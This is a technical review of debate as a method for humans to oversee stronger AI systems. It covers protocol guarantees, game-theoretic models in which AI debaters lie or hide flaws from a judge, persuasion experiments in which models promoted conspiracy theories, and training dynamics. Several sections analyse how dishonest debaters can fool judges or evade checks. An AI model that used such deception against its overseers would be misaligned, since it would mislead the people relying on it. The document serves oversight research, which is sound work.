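An honest Alice faces a different danger, because Bob can spread a large falsehood thinly over many sub-claims. Whether this works depends on the argument's sensitivity, $\rho$. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the main claim must be wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, so an argument with a low $\rho$ is robust.

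Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each is wrong with probability 10%, the expected number of errors is 6.6, so the probability of at least 17 errors is at most $6.6/17$, or 39%. So $\rho$ is $66/17$, or about 4. If the claim instead required all 99 papers to be right, a single error would overturn it and $\rho$ would be 99.

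With $\rho = 4$, Bob can shrink an error at most fourfold at each level without contradicting himself. If $d = 3$ and he first underestimates a true claim by 0.64, he can cut the error to 0.16, then 0.04, then 0.01, at which point the human judge exposes it. He gains $0.64/256 = 0.0025$ from the first lie but loses 0.01 on the last, because the stakes have increased fourfold at every level. With $\rho = 99$, he could shrink the error 99-fold at each level.

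Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected an error in the earlier version's definition of robustness. The old definition limited errors in the conditional probabilities of sub-claims, while the new one limits errors in each sub-claim's overall probability. The difference matters when errors occur together. If each of the 66 papers had at most a 10% chance of being wrong whatever was true of the others, 17 or more errors would occur about once in 5,000 cases. But Bob can give each paper only a 10% chance of being wrong and still claim a 39% chance that 17 are wrong. The corrected definition allows for such combinations.

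### What the protocol guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. Completeness covers an honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim and whose argument is robust. On nearly all such questions, her expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does. Soundness says that for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that holds her average payoff to at most

$$\frac{P}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

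where $P$ is the share of questions she answers correctly and $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, an honest Alice earns at least $1/256$, while one who is right 80% of the time earns at most $0.8/256 + \eta$. Soundness does not require robustness, so an Alice with a fragile argument may lose when she is right, but fragility doesn't help her win when she is wrong.

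Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true only if she splits claims into very few parts. With $q$ sub-claims, his work grows as $2^{3q}/\eta^2$, because he needs a probability for each of $2^q$ combinations. The factor $2^{3q}$ alone is about a billion for ten sub-claims and $10^{89}$ for 99. To tell the two Alices apart, $\eta$ must be below 0.0008, which multiplies the work by more than a million.

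The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists, not how to find it. It starts him with equal probabilities and corrects them whenever some simple test based on Alice's behaviour can distinguish them from the truth. After a limited number of corrections, no such test remains. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has.

Because Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium in which she commits first. In any approximate equilibrium of this kind, she answers correctly with probability above $1 - 5\epsilon$. This assumes that on almost every question she can give a robust argument and answer all its sub-claims. Exceptions to each condition can make up at most $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions. For 95% accuracy with $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, that allows one exception to each condition per 25,600 questions.

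### Checking a sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, removes Bob's probabilities. At each level, Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then checks how sensitive the argument is, and if its $\rho$ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random and they repeat the process on it, until they reach a claim that the human judge can decide.

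Bob doesn't always pick each sub-claim with the same probability. He gives sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ such that every set of errors $B$ that would overturn the main claim has a total weight of at least 1:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every such } B.$$

He then picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice is lying about the main claim, the sub-claims she misreported form one of these sets, so he picks a misreported one with probability at least $1/\rho$. Complexity theorists call this minimum the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the $\rho$ of prover-estimator debate.

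In the example with 99 papers, suppose Alice says that 66 support the claim. If she is lying about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Checking one of the 66 at random would then expose the lie at least a quarter of the time. But if she says that only 50 support the claim, she may have falsely listed only one paper, and a random check would have a 1 in 50 chance of finding it.

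| | Alice says 66 of 99 | Alice says 50 of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest false papers if the majority is a lie | 17 | 1 |
| Chance that one random check finds one | about 1/4 | 1/50 |
| $\rho$ | about 4 | 50 |
| $\rho^3$ | about 64 | 125,000 |

The weights are unequal when some sub-claims matter more than others. If the claim also needed one particular theorem to be true, the theorem would get a weight of 1 and each of the 66 papers a weight of $1/17$. The total would be about 4.9, so Bob would check the theorem about 20% of the time.

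Suppose that the verdict on each paper rests on 99 sub-claims, and each of those on 99 more, with two thirds of each 99 said to be true. There are $99^3$, or 970,299, sub-claims at the bottom, yet a single run exposes a lie with probability at least $1/4^3 = 1/64$. After 64 runs the chance of catching Alice at least once is 63%, and after about 290 it is 99%. Each run takes one human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one judgement, but the debaters would have to work through every sub-claim.

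The new guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate in two ways. It applies to every individual question, while the older one concerns Alice's average payoff over many questions. Honesty is also now a dominant strategy, since an honest Alice with a robust argument wins every run whatever Bob does, and Bob can follow the same procedure whatever Alice does. He needs to understand how the argument depends on its sub-claims, but not which of them are true. For a simple majority, the weights follow from symmetry, but a complicated rule may require considering up to $2^q$ sets of errors.

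The analysis so far treats the human judge's answers as correct by definition. If a judge wrongly rejected true claims 1% of the time, an honest Alice would get through 290 runs without a loss only about 5% of the time. Allowing her a few losses would not easily fix this, because a dishonest Alice might lose as few as 1.6% of runs, against 1% for an honest one. So at depth 3, the judge has to be right well over 99% of the time, or several people have to judge each final claim.

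### No protocol can make do with fewer checks

Li and colleagues also prove that about $\rho^d$ checks are necessary. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, a checker that errs with probability at most $\delta$ must consult human judgement at least

$$(1 - 2\delta)\,\rho^d$$

times. For $\rho^d = 64$ and an error rate of 10%, that is 52 times.

The proof shows that, however the checker distributes its queries over the final claims, some set of errors would reverse the main verdict but receives at most a fraction $1/\rho^d$ of those queries. If Alice makes those errors, the checker will usually see exactly what it would see if she were honest. The result holds even if Bob is honest, works with the judge and sees the whole argument. Bob's own predictions of human judgement count as queries, which is why doubly-efficient debate does not contradict the result.

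The theorem treats human judgement as a black box. The only way to learn what a person would say about a claim is to ask, and one answer can't be used to infer another. Every theory of debate that Li and colleagues discuss makes this assumption. Much stronger methods exist when the judge's procedure is an ordinary program that everyone can read. With these methods, a single untrusted agent can prove any claim in PSPACE to a polynomial-time judge, but they fail when part of the procedure is a black box.

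*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) nevertheless designs single-agent proofs for calculations that consult human judgement. According to Li and colleagues, these proofs work if the result would survive errors in a small fraction of the judgements, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a form of robustness. The second gives up the black-box assumption, and nothing suggests that human judgements follow such a pattern.

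### True claims that fail

Prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol both reject some true claims because the arguments for them are not robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a conclusion deserves suspicion if it depends on many uncertain judgements all being right. For example, if 50 papers must all support a claim and each paper's assessment is 99% reliable, the chance that all 50 assessments are right is 61%.

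The rule can still penalise honesty. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim and the limit on $\rho$ is 4. If Alice reports this truthfully, Bob objects and she loses. If she exaggerates and says 66, her argument passes the sensitivity test, and one random check finds a paper that doesn't support the claim only 24% of the time. Honesty is a dominant strategy only when the honest argument is robust, which this one isn't. Repeated checks would expose the exaggeration, so the true claim would fail either way. If only 49 papers supported the claim, making it false, the checks would expose a report of 66 only slightly faster, so the result is weak evidence of whether the claim is true.

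Alice needs only one robust argument, so she can look for another way to support the claim. That may not be possible in mathematics, where a proof typically fails if any step does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters write mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and leaving the rest to debate. The other option is to raise the limit on $\rho$ and run more checks. A limit of 50 would admit the honest count of 50 papers, but would require around 50 runs if the argument has one level and 125,000 if it has three.

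## Debaters with unequal persuasive power

In the protocols above, the judge can check a final sub-claim, so eloquence has little effect on the verdict. A judge who checks nothing must rely on how convincing each side sounds. The verdict then depends on the debaters' skill and goals, and on how easy each answer is to defend.

### A judge who adds up the evidence

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a debate among $n$ agents who all know the answer, before a judge who doesn't. The judge gives each possible answer a score, which starts at the logarithm of its prior probability, and picks the answer with the highest final score. Agents can always find evidence for whatever they defend. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of the answer it supports if that answer is false, and $1 + a$ if it is true, where $a$ is the evidence advantage of truth.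 If false answers are easier to support, $a$ is negative. Like the judge in feature debate, this judge ignores the fact that an interested party selected the evidence.

The agents commit to answers one after another, and each sees the earlier choices. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer without hearing any evidence. Otherwise, each agent presents one piece of evidence per round for $T$ rounds, and the judge decides. One agent, drawn at random from those who backed the winning answer, gets a prize. Each agent's payoff is

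$$U = I + \varepsilon R,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the agent gets the prize and $R$ is 1 if the judge is right. An agent with a negative $\varepsilon$ would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

Sornwanee assumes two possible answers, $|a| < 1/n$, $|\varepsilon| < 1/n^2$, and a debate long enough for the evidence to outweigh the prior. Under these conditions, the answer with more backers wins, and the true answer wins a tie if $a$ is positive. If the judge initially gives the truth a probability of 10%, the evidence must close a log-odds gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which takes 22 rounds with $a = 0.1$.

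Take $a = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = -0.1$, and suppose there are two agents. The table gives the second agent's expected payoffs.

| First agent's answer | Second tells the truth | Second lies |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| False | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The second agent does better by telling the truth in both cases. The first agent foresees this and expects to lose if it lies and to share the prize if it doesn't. Both therefore tell the truth, although both would prefer the judge to be wrong.

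With three agents, backward induction starts from the last one.

| Earlier answers | Third tells the truth | Third lies |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.23 | −0.1 |
| One true, one false | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Both false | 0 | 0.33 |

The third agent joins the first two if they agree and otherwise sides with the falsehood. If the first agent has told the truth, the second gets 0.5 by lying, because the third joins it and they split the prize two ways. It would get 0.23 if all three told the truth. If the first agent has lied, the second gets 0.33 by lying too and nothing by telling the truth. The other two will therefore lie whatever the first agent does, so it lies as well, and the judge accepts the unanimous falsehood without hearing any evidence.

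Sornwanee proves that the pattern continues. When $a$ is positive and $\varepsilon$ is negative, every agent tells the truth if $n$ is even and lies if $n$ is odd. The converse theorem shows that when $a$ is negative and $\varepsilon$ is positive, odd groups tell the truth and even groups lie. Parity matters because only an even group can tie. The sign of $a$ decides the outcome when a tie is possible, and the sign of $\varepsilon$ decides it otherwise.

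### How fragile the result is

The result for an odd number of agents is sensitive to very small preferences. In the middle row of the last table, the third agent would be indifferent if $\varepsilon$ were zero, so a preference of one millionth in either direction is enough to switch all three agents between truth and falsehood. Only the last agent's preference matters. If the third agent has $\varepsilon = 0.1$ while the other two keep −0.1, it breaks ties in favour of the truth, and working backwards again shows that all three tell the truth.

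The order in which agents commit also matters. If three agents chose simultaneously, unanimous truth and unanimous falsehood would both be Nash equilibria, because a lone dissenter always loses.

The result for two agents is much more robust because telling the truth is a dominant strategy. It holds whether the agents choose in sequence or simultaneously, and for any $\varepsilon$ above −0.5. But it depends on the evidence. If $a$ is negative, both agents lie, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to be right. If $a$ is positive but only 0.01, the debate in the example needs 220 rounds instead of 22, and in a shorter debate both agents would defend the falsehood that the judge already believes.

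Sornwanee keeps $a$ constant for simplicity but notes that it could vary with the true answer. If it does, a long debate between two agents finds the truth only on questions where the truth is easier to argue for, even if $a$ is positive on average.

### Skill as a rating

All of Sornwanee's agents are equally persuasive. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model differences in skill with Elo ratings, which were developed for chess. If the judge has a rating of $E_J$ and the debaters have a rating of $E_D$, the judge reaches the right verdict with probability

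$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_D - E_J)/400}}.$$

A judge succeeds half the time when the ratings are equal, and one time in 11 when the judge is rated 400 points lower. A model's rating at a particular task depends on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues take from a public leaderboard based on people's votes. As general ability increases, the task rating is flat at first, then rises in a straight line, then levels off.

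Thirteen models debated and judged 20 questions from each of four datasets, with three rounds per debate. On three of the datasets, more capable models were better judges. But more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. This makes sense if a stronger model improves the case for both answers equally.

Engels and colleagues' best-known figure for debate is a success rate of 51.7% when the debaters are 400 points ahead of the judge in general ability. This is the rate for a chain of oversight rather than a single debate. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Two steps that each succeed 72% of the time would give about 52%. Debate's rate is higher than the 9.4–13.5% they estimate for three other oversight games, but a judge who tosses a coin in a single debate is right half the time, whereas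 random play almost never wins the other games.

The estimate assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, that the steps are independent and that the linear trends continue. Engels and colleagues also don't account for some answers being easier to defend than others. Because the formula puts both debaters on the same side, it can't describe a skilled liar facing a less skilled honest opponent.

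Neither paper combines evidence and skill, but a simple sum shows what experiments would have to measure. Let $\ell_0$ be the log odds that a judge picks the truth before the debate, and $E_h$ and $E_d$ the ratings of the honest and dishonest debaters. Afterwards the log odds are

$$\ell_0 + aT + \frac{E_h - E_d}{174},$$

where 174 converts rating points into log odds. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and the evidence contributes $aT = 0.4$. Between equally skilled debaters, the truth wins 60% of the time. A dishonest debater who is 70 points stronger cancels this advantage, and one who is 200 points stronger reduces the truth's chances to 32%.

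Experimenters can separate a debater's skill from the advantage of arguing for the truth. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) measures skill by a debater's win rate after it argues both sides of each question, so any advantage of the truth cancels out. It measures the judge's accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model, so that the debaters are equally skilled.

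### One persuader and no opponent

The simplest test of $a$ is to compare how far the same model can move people towards the truth and away from it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false, so arguing against them nearly always meant arguing for the truth. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is calculated from the other two, treating the effect of arguing for a theory as 1 and the effect of arguing against it as $1 + a$.

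| Model | Rise when arguing for | Fall when arguing against | Implied $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −0.11 |

When the models were free to invent evidence, arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage, though it produced large changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it.

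Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims gave the truth a large advantage. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the conspiracy theory as instructed in about 15% of cases, but its arguments were also weaker when it complied. This fits the game-theoretic results on debaters who can withhold evidence but not forge it. The remaining effect shows the limits of such a rule, because a model can still mislead people by selecting which true facts to present.

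The experiments also give some evidence of what an opponent could do. After the model without safeguards had argued for a theory, participants had another conversation that rebutted its false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This supports the idea that a lie is easier to refute than to tell, but belief may also have fallen because participants learned that the first model had misled them and because the rebuttal came last.

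Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions about science, logic and probability. In their first experiment, the final conversation was about a question the participant was unsure about. GPT-4.5 talked people into the true answer 76% of the time and into the false one 82% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. In their fourth, participants started out confident, and the persuader was either GPT-5 or another participant.

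| Persuader | Succeeded when arguing for the truth | Succeeded when arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |
| Another person | 65% | 33% |

Human persuaders were clearly more persuasive when they argued for the truth. GPT-5 probably was too, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5 arguing for a falsehood was about as persuasive as a person arguing for the truth, so a difference in skill can cancel the truth's advantage. However, these persuaders never faced each other, and an opponent might have exposed GPT-5's weaker arguments.

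### Debates before human judges

The best recent evidence on debates in which each debater faces an opponent comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), accepted at NeurIPS 2026. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. People chose the statement they thought was true, read three rounds of debate and chose again. Among the 92 people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as nineteen switched to the true statement and four switched away from it.

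The starting figure was below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers wrote each false statement to fit a broader misconception, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They balanced the sample so that about half the participants held the misconception. The 45 who held it chose the true statement only 20.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the other 47.

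Chance probably played a part too, since groups recruited for other versions of the experiment started close to 50%. People who have guessed unusually badly tend to do better when they answer again, with or without a debate. With only 92 people, 57.6% is also within the margin of error of 50%.

Another 232 people read a debate and answered again before discussing it in groups. Among all 324 readers, the share of correct answers rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly better than chance. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.5, which is 0.41 in log odds or about 70 rating points. Because copies of one model argued both sides, this increase is an estimate of $aT$ for debaters of equal skill.

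People who instead questioned a single adviser, assigned to either the true or the false statement, did not become more accurate (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with a single adviser, even when they had strong prior beliefs.

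### Debates before model judges

Model judges gained less from the same debates. Carro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. They also told judges to adopt a general belief that was either true or false, which lowered starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy by 7 points for GPT-4o and 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made little difference to the other three commercial models. A judge that stuck to its assigned belief may simply have been following instructions.

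One explanation is that the stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so the debaters had little to add. Two experiments from 2024 support this. Khan and colleagues let debaters read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped more. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that when the debaters had no hidden passage, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly. They also warned that a single adviser is an easy baseline to beat, because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

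For training, the judge's accuracy matters less than how much a debater gains by defending the truth. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) measure this gain by comparing the probabilities the judge assigns to an agent's answer when the agent defends the truth and when it defends a falsehood. With GPT-4o mini judging answers to 100 school maths problems, the difference was about 0.70 in debates and between 0.14 and 0.18 when the judge could question a single adviser.

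Most of the 0.70 came from the judge's own knowledge, though. Without hearing any arguments, the judge gave true answers a probability 0.62 higher than false ones, and debate added only about 0.08. The judge's own knowledge is the $\ell_0$ term in the combined formula. On questions the judge knows nothing about, nearly all of the reward for honesty would have to come from the debate.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that honesty was more advantageous when both debaters were more persuasive, as Khan's results suggest. Raising both ratings equally doesn't change the formula's result, so $a$ would have to grow with the debaters' skill to explain this. The flat debater ratings of Engels and colleagues suggest that it doesn't. Both sets of experiments were small, so the conflict may come from the choice of questions.

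### The terms that nobody has measured

None of these experiments estimates $\varepsilon$. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest evidence in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They recorded four models' views on 145 moral and political questions, then asked the models which side they wanted to argue before a judge described as disagreeing with them. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own, so winning evidently mattered more to them than defending their own view. But Sornwanee's result for odd groups depends on whether debaters would prefer the judge to be right or wrong when winning is not at stake, and the experiment doesn't show this.

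The same models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. A debater that believes a falsehood may therefore argue for it better than a liar would, and tests in which experimenters assign the false side would miss this. When debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second, an effect that neither Sornwanee's model nor the rating formula includes.

The values of $a$ above are averages over many questions, so they can't show how often falsehood is easier to defend. They also don't show what happens when the dishonest debater is more skilled. To find out, researchers could have a strong model argue for the false answer against a weaker model before human judges, then swap sides and repeat the debate on the same questions.

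## Whether training reaches the honest equilibrium

A proof that honesty is an equilibrium shows that two honest debaters would have no reason to change, but not that debaters who start out dishonest will become honest. Training is a dynamical system whose state is the debaters' current pair of strategies and whose update rule moves each strategy towards whatever has been winning. The honest equilibrium is a fixed point of this rule, but it may not be stable.

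### Learning that circles the equilibrium

Suppose Alice must hide a flaw in either the first or the second half of an argument, and Bob has time to check only one half. Bob wins if he checks the half with the flaw, and otherwise Alice wins. This game is matching pennies. In its only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses either half with equal probability, so Bob finds the flaw half the time.

Let both players learn by multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule. If $v_i$ is the payoff that option $i$ would earn on average against the opponent's current strategy, the player's probability of choosing it becomes

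$$p_i(t+1) = \frac{p_i(t)\,e^{\eta v_i(t)}}{\sum_j p_j(t)\,e^{\eta v_j(t)}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. Let $p_A$ be the probability that Alice uses the first half and $p_B$ the probability that Bob checks it, and let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the corresponding log odds. If a win pays $+1$, a loss pays $-1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the rule becomes

$$\ell_A(t+1) = \ell_A(t) - (2p_B(t) - 1), \qquad \ell_B(t+1) = \ell_B(t) + (2p_A(t) - 1).$$

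Bob moves towards the half Alice favours, while Alice moves away from the half Bob favours. The table starts with Alice's strategy slightly off balance and shows the rounds in which it reverses direction.

| Round | $p_A$ | $p_B$ | Average of $p_A$ so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 23 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 34 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

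Alice's swings keep widening, but from round 4 onwards her average stays between 0.43 and 0.56. Bob's log odds are a running total of Alice's leanings, so her average over the first $T$ rounds is exactly $\tfrac12 + \ell_B(T)/(2T)$. The log odds grow about like $\sqrt{T}$, so the average approaches one half while the strategies move away from it.

Multiplicative weights is a no-regret learning method, meaning that a player's average payoff approaches that of the best single strategy in hindsight. When two such learners play a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies the strategies themselves, in the limit of infinitely small steps. If the equilibrium gives every option some probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely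 often. In matching pennies, the product $p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)$ is highest at the equilibrium and never changes during play, so players who start away from the equilibrium can't reach it. Their regret still falls as fast as $1/t$, so low regret doesn't show that the strategies have settled.

With steps of ordinary size, the players spiral outwards, as in the table, where the product falls from 0.06 to 0.002. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this happens even if the players use different step sizes or reduce them over time. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) analyses a random version of the rule and finds that play concentrates on nearly deterministic strategies, the opposite of equilibrium play.

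### When the last model is the one deployed

Suppose a developer stops training after round 28 and deploys Bob as a checker. At that point Bob checks the first half only 2% of the time, so he would miss 98% of the flaws hidden there. His average strategy up to then would have caught 49% of them. To deploy that average, the developer would have to keep a copy of Bob from every round and pick one at random for each debate, because averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their strategies.

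The alternative is to change the learning rule so that the latest strategies converge, which is called last-iterate convergence. In the optimistic version of multiplicative weights, each player replaces the latest payoff $v(t)$ with $2v(t) - v(t-1)$, in effect predicting that the most recent change will repeat. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that this makes the latest strategies converge. Near the equilibrium of the flaw-hiding game, the ordinary rule with $\eta = 0.5$ multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1.12 each round, while the optimistic rule eventually multiplies it by about 0.71. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general way to convert methods whose average strategies converge into methods whose latest strategies converge.

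The extragradient method takes a trial step, evaluates the payoffs there, and uses them to update from the original position. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) adapts it to language models that learn from human preferences, and proves that the latest model approaches the equilibrium exponentially fast. The proof assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately, but in a neural network, changing one response's probability also changes others.

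Convergence is slower if each player learns only the result of the round it played. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026), the players' average strategies can approach equilibrium at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ in this case, but no method can guarantee with high probability that their latest strategies do so faster than $t^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.01 of equilibrium takes 10,000 rounds at the first rate and 100 million at the second. Hait and colleagues recover the faster rate for players who also see their opponent's actions. Debaters are in this more favourable position because they read each other's arguments.

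### Dominant strategies and commitment as training targets

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also show that ordinary learning can converge in a zero-sum game only if there is a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises. A game in which honesty is strictly better whatever the opponent does meets this condition. In the debate cut down to its opening move, with a judge who sides with the truth 80% of the time, honesty's payoff is always 0.6 higher than falsehood's. With $\eta = 0.5$, the log odds of honesty therefore rise by 0.3 per round, and a debater that starts out honest 10% of the time is honest 99% of the time after 23 rounds. Neither debater's progress depends on the other's, so their strategies don't cycle. With a judge who sides with the truth only 40% of the time, the same rule leads steadily to falsehood.

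*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that dominant strategies are "much more stable and tractable" to train for than Stackelberg equilibria, but it reports no training runs. The calculation above supports this only in part, because honesty in that protocol is only weakly dominant. It is never worse than lying, but it is better only if Bob checks properly. Even if he does, a lie may lose only one run in 64 when the argument has three levels with a sensitivity of 4 at each. The payoff for honesty is then just 0.03 higher than for lying, and honesty takes about 435 rounds to climb from 10% to 99%.

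Until Bob learns to check, Alice has no incentive to be honest. Once she is always honest, Bob loses whatever he does, so his reward no longer trains him to keep checking. A designer could avoid both problems by having a program, rather than a trained debater, choose the sub-claims with the prescribed probabilities.

For a Stackelberg guarantee such as that of prover-estimator debate, training can imitate Alice's commitment by fully retraining Bob after every change to her. In the flaw-hiding game, this limits Alice's cycling. If she favours one half at all, Bob always checks that half, and her next update pushes her back, so with small steps she stays close to 50%. Bob still jumps from one half to the other, so only Alice would be fit to deploy. The method also takes a lot of compute, and it fails if Bob's training doesn't find the winning reply.

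### Too many arguments to list

Multiplicative weights stores a probability for every option and updates it each round. No computer could do this for even one round when the options are whole arguments, because there are $N = 2^{1000}$ possible messages of 1,000 bits. The number of debates needed is less of an obstacle. Total regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{T \log N}$, so, ignoring constants, about 280,000 debates would bring the average regret down to 0.05.

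*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list with an oracle, a procedure that returns the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. A capable language model might serve as the oracle. But always playing the best reply to the past is not enough, because it is predictable. If Alice knows that Bob always checks the half she has used more often, she can beat him every time. With only this kind of oracle, an efficient learner's regret can grow with $\sqrt{N}$.

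A smooth oracle adds random noise to each option's total payoff before choosing the best one. The noise makes the choice hard to predict when options are nearly tied, but has little effect when one is far ahead. With one call to such an oracle per round, regret falls back to the order of $\sqrt{T\log N}$, which is enough for average play to approach equilibrium in a zero-sum debate. This guarantee assumes that the oracle finds the best reply, which it may fail to do against an obfuscated argument.

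Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of noise on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. After each round, the judge reported how likely it thought each answer was. Adding noise to these reports and sampling the debaters' words at a temperature of 0.8 made the judge choose the right answer more often than in debates without randomness. The evidence is weak, with a one-sided $p$-value of 0.045 for the best of three variants. Chen and colleagues didn't train the debaters, so the experiment can't show whether noise helps them learn.

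*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) exploits the fact that most possible messages are useless. It assumes that every argument in an unknown set of $r$ good arguments earns more than any argument outside the set, whatever the opponent does. The learner starts with one arbitrary argument and, in the early rounds, keeps adding best replies to a short list. By the assumption, every reply it adds is a good argument. The learner then runs an ordinary learning rule on the list.

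This controls swap regret, the amount a player could have gained by consistently replacing each argument with some other one. Total swap regret is of order $\sqrt{T r^3 \log r}$, which doesn't depend on $N$. Doubling the number of good arguments multiplies the number of debates needed by a little more than eight.

The assumption fits the difference between relevant speech and gibberish better than it fits rebuttal, where an argument's value depends on what the opponent has said. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest extending the model to such cases. They have not yet tried the method on language models. The good arguments in the model are those that earn the most, so they include any that reliably fool the judge. Both this result and that of Chen and colleagues apply to play over many rounds, not to the last strategy.

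### Learning what an unknown judge accepts

Both oracle models take the judge's payoffs as fixed and assume that the equilibrium answer is correct. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) instead studies debaters who must find out what the judge accepts. In each round, the debaters get a question, which may be new. Alice answers yes or no and defends her answer, Bob attacks it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and they never see the true answers. Lechner and colleagues count mistakes, which are the rounds in which Alice gives the wrong answer.

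In some rounds, Alice names the true answer and defends it so well that Bob can't win. Bob's regret $R_B$ is the number of rounds he loses apart from these. Alice could win every round if she knew the judge, so her regret $R_A$ is simply the number of rounds she loses. Every mistake happens in a round that Bob could have won, and one of the two debaters loses each such round. Therefore

$$\text{mistakes} \le R_A + R_B.$$

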